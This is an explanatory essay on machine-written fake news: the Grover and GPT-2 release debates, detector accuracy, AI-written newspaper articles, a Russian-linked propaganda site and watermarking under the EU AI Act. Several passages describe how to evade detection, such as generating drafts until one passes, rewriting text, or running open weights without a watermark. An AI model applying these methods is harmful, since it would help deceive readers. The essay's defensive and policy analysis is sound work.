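Schuster and colleagues argue that the results arise because a language model writes true and false statements in much the same style, whereas people's style tends to change when they lie. Earlier research had used such changes to detect deception. Outside information helped much more than style did. A volunteer judging Grover's answers scored 0.68 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while another who could look things up scored 0.84. Zellers and colleagues had acknowledged in their conclusion that their detectors "primarily leverage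 distributional features rather than evidence", and they recommended that future detectors check claims against outside knowledge.

### How accurate detectors are now

The best detectors have become much better since 2019 at the narrower task of telling whether a machine wrote a text. Pangram is a commercial trained classifier that does not rely on perplexity. Its developers repeatedly retrain it on difficult human texts to reduce false alarms. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found near-zero error rates for Pangram, while open-source alternatives misclassified up to 78% of human text. Their open-source comparison used RoBERTa, the design that beat GPT-2 in 2019, so that design does not guarantee a good detector.

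The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in 2026 on 495 human passages, all written before ChatGPT's release, and on text from Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms, while Originality.ai flagged 19 of the human passages. None of the three missed more than 0.7% of ordinary machine-written text. Zero false alarms in 495 passages is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%.

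Larger samples suggest a much lower rate of false alarms. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from before 2022. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, found that Pangram raised no false alarms on 9,687 English human-written documents from public benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon raised one. Both detected 97% of fully machine-written texts, although Gemini had only a prompt and no training for the task.

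At those rates, a platform with 100 machine-written articles among 10,000 uploads would correctly flag 97 and wrongly flag about one human-written article, compared with the 792 implied by Grover's 92% accuracy. Performance on new articles is less certain. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human. If those were all mistakes, the platform would wrongly flag about 50 articles at that rate. But nobody could verify who wrote the articles, so some may have been machine-written.

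Detectors are also weaker in languages other than English and on text that people and machines wrote together. In the web study, Pangram detected about 71% of non-English machine-written texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low false-alarm rates on essays from before ChatGPT when it counted only "AI" labels, but much higher rates when it also counted "mixed" labels. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) argues that false alarms remain a major problem even for Pangram, because the rate depends on how much machine involvement makes a text count as machine-written. One benchmark that Desai and colleagues used includes human texts in which a model changed a median of only 2% of the words.

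### Machine-written text in newspapers

Mixed authorship already occurs in ordinary journalism. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% as machine-written and another 3.9% as mixed. The combined share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Weather stories had the highest average score for likely machine writing.

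Two of the researchers work for Pangram's developer, but they included checks on its results. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT (0.1%). If that rate also applied to the newspaper sample, about one flag in a hundred would be a false alarm. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 98.4% of articles labelled human but only 78.4% of those labelled machine-written, possibly because the two detectors treat mixed text differently.

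These articles are a problem for the proposal that platforms scan news uploads for neural fake news. In 2019 a machine-written article was unusual enough to be suspicious. Now a scan would flag many articles from legitimate newspapers. Readers would often have had no warning, since 193 of 200 flagged articles had no disclosure of AI use.

A flag is some evidence that an article is inaccurate. Russell and colleagues manually checked 100 articles labelled machine-written and 100 labelled human for invented quotations, wrong statistics and similar errors. They found at least one error in 41 of those labelled machine-written and 5 of those labelled human. A platform that removed every flagged article as false would have taken down 59 in which the researchers found no such errors, and left up 5 in which they did.

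## The case for releasing generators and the GPT-2 debate

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Three months later, Zellers and colleagues presented Grover and argued that publishing strong generators was important for defending against machine-written fake news. Both groups nevertheless released their models in stages.

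| 2019 | GPT-2 | Grover |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | |
| May | 355 million weights | Paper |
| June | | Code and the two smaller models; Grover-Mega for approved researchers |
| August | 774 million weights | |
| September | | Grover-Mega for everyone |
| November | 1.5 billion weights | |

Both groups also gave selected researchers early access to their largest models. OpenAI negotiated agreements with four research organisations, which received the weights or could generate text through a secure interface. Grover's developers used an application form and checked each applicant. By the time Rowan Zellers explained the policy in The Gradient, they had sent Grover-Mega to more than 30 teams. Zellers wrote that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired it, and in August OpenAI listed the Grover group among those that had "explicitly adopted similar staged release approaches".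 On 17 September the group stopped requiring the form, reasoning that other large models were public by then and that Grover-Mega was of little use to anyone outside the field.

In November, OpenAI said it was publishing the full GPT-2 partly to help others detect the model's output, a reason much like Zellers's. It also argued that releasing the full model after the smaller versions added little risk. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. Other developers had released larger models since August, and OpenAI kept to its plan mainly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

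### The argument and the replies

Zellers's case in The Gradient rests on three premises:

1. Current generators can do only limited harm. Grover and GPT-2 could not keep up human-quality prose for a whole article, and detectors caught most of what they wrote. Propaganda also has to stay on message, so an adversary would still need a lot of human labour to direct the model.
2. Withholding the weights would not stop a serious adversary, who could train a model like Grover-Mega for about $35,000 and would probably pay for a larger one.
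3. Research on defences needs the weights. Researchers should study the strongest attack available, and fine-tuning the generator turns it into the best detector.

Zellers considered letting researchers query the model without seeing its weights, but thought this would either fail to prevent misuse or hold back work on defences. The third premise supports giving the weights to researchers, as the group did in June, much more strongly than it supports giving them to everyone. The group justified the September release on other grounds.

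The second and third premises are also in tension. If $35,000 is a small sum, defenders can train their own generator. The argument works best if attackers have money that defenders lack, and Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, had made that point the day after OpenAI's announcement. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) expected the most serious threat to come from a foreign government that could easily afford its own model. Withholding GPT-2 would mostly keep it from small organisations, and Howard thought the only practical defence was for the people affected to use the same tools. But he also valued the delay. In computer security, people who find a flaw are expected to help others prepare before publishing the details, and he did not want AI researchers to abandon that norm. He concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI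 should release the model.

In OpenAI's reply to Zellers, Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release had benefits for defence but argued that "releasing models enables misuse itself and defenses are not impenetrable". They accepted that publishing OpenAI's detector carried the same risk, because an adversary could use it to evade detection. The simplest method is to generate many drafts and keep one that the detector labels human. If a detector misses 8% of machine-written articles and its errors are independent from draft to draft, an attacker needs about twelve drafts on average to evade it, which a program that writes an article in seconds can produce quickly.

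Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient, made the strongest outside argument for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones. Knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin could have his enemies removed from photographs because few people knew photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop did limited damage because everyone had heard of it. Zhang accepted a short delay before release, provided OpenAI committed to a date.

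In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, AI labels did not make messages less persuasive. This result counts only partly against Zhang's idea, because Zhang was mostly concerned with general scepticism towards fabricated evidence.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, made the opposing case in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. His main worry was astroturfing, or faking popular support. Campaigns that post near-identical comments are easy to spot, and paying people to write varied ones is slow and expensive. A language model could write any number of short, varied comments in support of any cause. Zelikman doubted that people could adapt as they had to Photoshop, because text is the main way people communicate online and every adaptation he could think of had serious drawbacks. Sites could verify every user and give up anonymity, or people could listen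 only to those they already trusted.

Zelikman conceded that someone would probably publish an equivalent model within months, and that the governments and companies with the most to gain could build their own. He still supported withholding GPT-2 because he thought it gave lawmakers time and pressed them to act. He also supported giving the model to non-profit institutions under contract for defined research, which is close to what both groups did with their largest models.

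Grover's detector was poorly suited to machine-written comments, because Zellers and colleagues had built it for whole articles and left comments to future research. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector passed 90% accuracy only for texts of at least about 70 words, which is longer than many comments.

Zellers was not satisfied with how his own group had decided. Checking applicants took a lot of time, and the group had written the rules by itself, so another laboratory could release a larger generator the next day under different rules. He called for shared norms that would encourage reproducible research but discourage publishing an attack without a defence. One possibility was that researchers would publish code for a smaller version of a dangerous model, and peer reviewers would vote on whether to release the full weights.

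### What replication cost

The cost estimate is easy to check. Zellers and colleagues trained Grover-Mega for two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised AI chips, at $0.30 per core-hour:

256 cores × 14 days × 24 hours × $0.30 ≈ $25,800

They put this cost at $25,000 and spent another $10,000 collecting the data, for a total of $35,000. That covers one successful run but not salaries, the smaller models or any failed attempts, so a group starting from nothing would have paid more. For GPT-2, Howard estimated about $50,000 for a month on ten rented servers, then doubled it to allow for trial and error. A group could instead buy about $20,000 of hardware and train for ten months.

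After OpenAI's August release, a group at Brown University published its own version of the full GPT-2 model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had done the work. They valued the computing time, which Google provided, at about $50,000. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried. They published it partly because Zellers had found that large language models are valuable for detecting the text such models write.

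The Brown replication supports Zellers's second premise, but it is not independent evidence, because the students started from Grover's published code. They changed the training objective to match GPT-2's and kept most of Grover's settings, which spared them much of the trial and error that Howard had allowed for. Grover's release therefore made it cheaper to replicate the model that OpenAI was still withholding.

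By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would release his replication but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Withholding GPT-2 could delay public access to a comparable model by some months, but it could not have stopped a well-funded state from getting one.

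### Whether defenders needed the weights

Zellers's third premise depends on a generator being the best detector of its own text, and the later results on RoBERTa and cross-detection show that this is often false. Defenders can also train a detector like RoBERTa on a generator's output without having the generator's weights. In May 2019 OpenAI published samples from all four sizes of GPT-2, including the two it was still withholding. This compromise, which Zellers had not discussed, let outsiders start work on detecting the largest model's text six months before they could run the model.

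However, a fixed collection of samples shows only how the model writes at the settings its developer chose, and detectors trained on one setting can fail on another. Researchers need the weights to find out what happens when an attacker fine-tunes the model, as the Middlebury researchers did with GPT-2. Schuster and colleagues needed Grover's weights to show that its detector was poor at separating true text from false. Releasing Grover helped research on defences, although some of the most useful results were about how its detector failed.

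The larger gap in the argument is that an attacker could use a bigger model than the one released. In The Gradient, Zellers wrote that the true danger lay in "even bigger models", which a well-funded adversary would train for itself. Zellers and colleagues concluded that Grover remained an effective detector "even when the generator is much larger". But their detectors were clearly less accurate against a larger Grover than against one the same size as the detector. Publishing Grover-Mega therefore helped defenders least against the bigger models that Zellers considered the true danger.

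### Misuse since 2019

The first months seemed to prove Zellers right about harm. OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that they had written code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the announcement, and it had faded by mid-May. By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This monitoring could detect misuse by amateurs, but OpenAI acknowledged that it was unlikely to detect misuse by a state, and the company knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

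The quality of the text was less reassuring, as 72% of one group in another Cornell survey found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. But a person had first picked out the better GPT-2 articles, which supports Zellers's point that the models still needed human direction. Solaiman and colleagues also thought it was hard to get consistently convincing messages from a model without human oversight, but warned that a simple public interface could one day let unskilled people misuse such models.

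The best-documented later case fits that warning. DC Weekly, the Russian-linked site that began rewriting articles by machine in September 2023, used OpenAI's GPT-3, according to a model-generated notice left in one of the published stories. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 as an online service and did not publish its weights, so the operators did not need a released generator or the money to train one. Wack and colleagues could reconstruct much of the operation from such leftover text. The operators told the model to take a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO, or to slant stories in favour of Donald Trump. They also had a model score news stories for importance, presumably to choose which ones to rewrite.

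Before the switch, the site could only copy, so it took articles from outlets that already had the slant it wanted. Afterwards it could take a Fox News report, or translate one from Russian state media, and add the slant itself. Few of these articles were neural fake news in Zellers's sense. They mainly made the site look like a working newspaper, while the operators used it to plant more than a dozen invented stories. One claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. A detector of machine-written text might have flagged the other articles and so cast doubt on the site, but it would not have identified the false stories.

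Labour costs help explain the appeal of such tools. At its height in 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 posts, memes and comments a week with a staff of 400, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week between April and November 2023, though it copied them for most of that time, and the size of its staff is unknown.

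By 2025 the practice had spread. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) described a pro-Russian group that used AI and imitated news organisations such as ABC and Politico. An investigator at Alethea, which tracks disinformation, told Axios that AI had lowered costs enough for many more firms to sell influence campaigns as a service. Over the same period the US government cut the offices at the FBI, the State Department and its cybersecurity agency that had shared information about foreign campaigns with companies.

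Zellers limited his first premise to the models of 2019, and it holds up well for them. It does not hold for current models, which need much less human direction. But the DC Weekly case also counts against relying on secrecy, because a company can keep its weights private and still sell propagandists access to the model.

### Supplying a detector with the generator

European law now includes a version of Zellers's proposed norm that nobody should publish an attack without a defence. In 2023, Alistair Knott, Dino Pedreschi and colleagues proposed that a company should have to provide a reliable detector before it releases a generative model to the public. The EU's AI Act now requires something close to this. Under Article 50, as quoted by CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, providers of systems that generate "synthetic audio, image, video or text content" must mark the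 output so that machines can detect it.

For text, the usual mark is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model normally uses random numbers to draw each token. With a watermark, it calculates those numbers from a secret key and the preceding few words. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely after "The weather today was cold and", the key and the preceding words determine which one the model picks. Someone with the key can later check whether the text contains that word.

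One match means little, because a person would choose the same word half the time. But in this simplified case, the probability that n even choices all match by chance is

(1/2)ⁿ

which is about one in a million for 20 choices. This is why longer texts are easier to identify. It also explains why a watermark is weak in factual passages and computer code, where often only one token is right and the key has nothing to decide.

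Grover's detector relied on the generator's imperfections, which shrink as models improve. Solaiman and colleagues expected content-based detection to fail eventually, once models wrote exactly as people do. A watermark avoids this problem because the provider adds the pattern deliberately. But a complete rewrite removes it, and the key identifies only text from one company's models. According to Anthropic, a match also cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, or whether the text is true.

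The EU duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. The maximum fine for ignoring it is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Under the final version, providers watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and offer a detector that is in principle free (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). By 2 February 2027, they must also make their detectors work together, so that nobody has to try each company's tool. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have all signed the provider section. OpenAI had earlier dropped a plan to watermark text after almost 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed said they would use it less if it did.

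The 200-token threshold leaves out much of what worried Zelikman. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, puts it at roughly 150 words. He reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who like Pedreschi co-chaired the drafting of the code, justified the threshold by saying that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. Most social media comments fall below the threshold, so a campaign of fake comments could use a compliant service and leave no watermark.

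California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. As passed in 2024, it requires large providers to mark generated images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool, but it does not cover text, including propaganda articles.

Anthropic now watermarks text from all the Claude models listed in its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, including those released before August. Its text detector is still in private preview. Regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups can apply to use it, as can some businesses that have to check their own Claude output. That list does not mention the platforms that Zellers wanted to scan news as people upload it. Ordinary readers cannot use the detector, whereas anyone could paste an article into Grover's public demo. One advantage of restricted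 access is that attackers cannot easily test rewritten drafts against the detector.

Models with published weights remain the hardest case because the watermark is added as the program draws each token, and anyone who runs a model on their own computer controls that step and can leave the watermark out. Google has published its text-watermarking code for use with open models, according to InfoQ (2026), but this helps only if the person running the model wants the watermark. The first draft of the EU code suggested that developers of open-weight models build a mark into the weights during training, as JD Supra's *EU AI Act* describes. The final version softened the requirements for marking at the model level. Defenders facing a campaign that runs a downloaded model without a watermark still depend on trained detectors and on evidence about the accounts that spread the text, much as they did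 in 2019.
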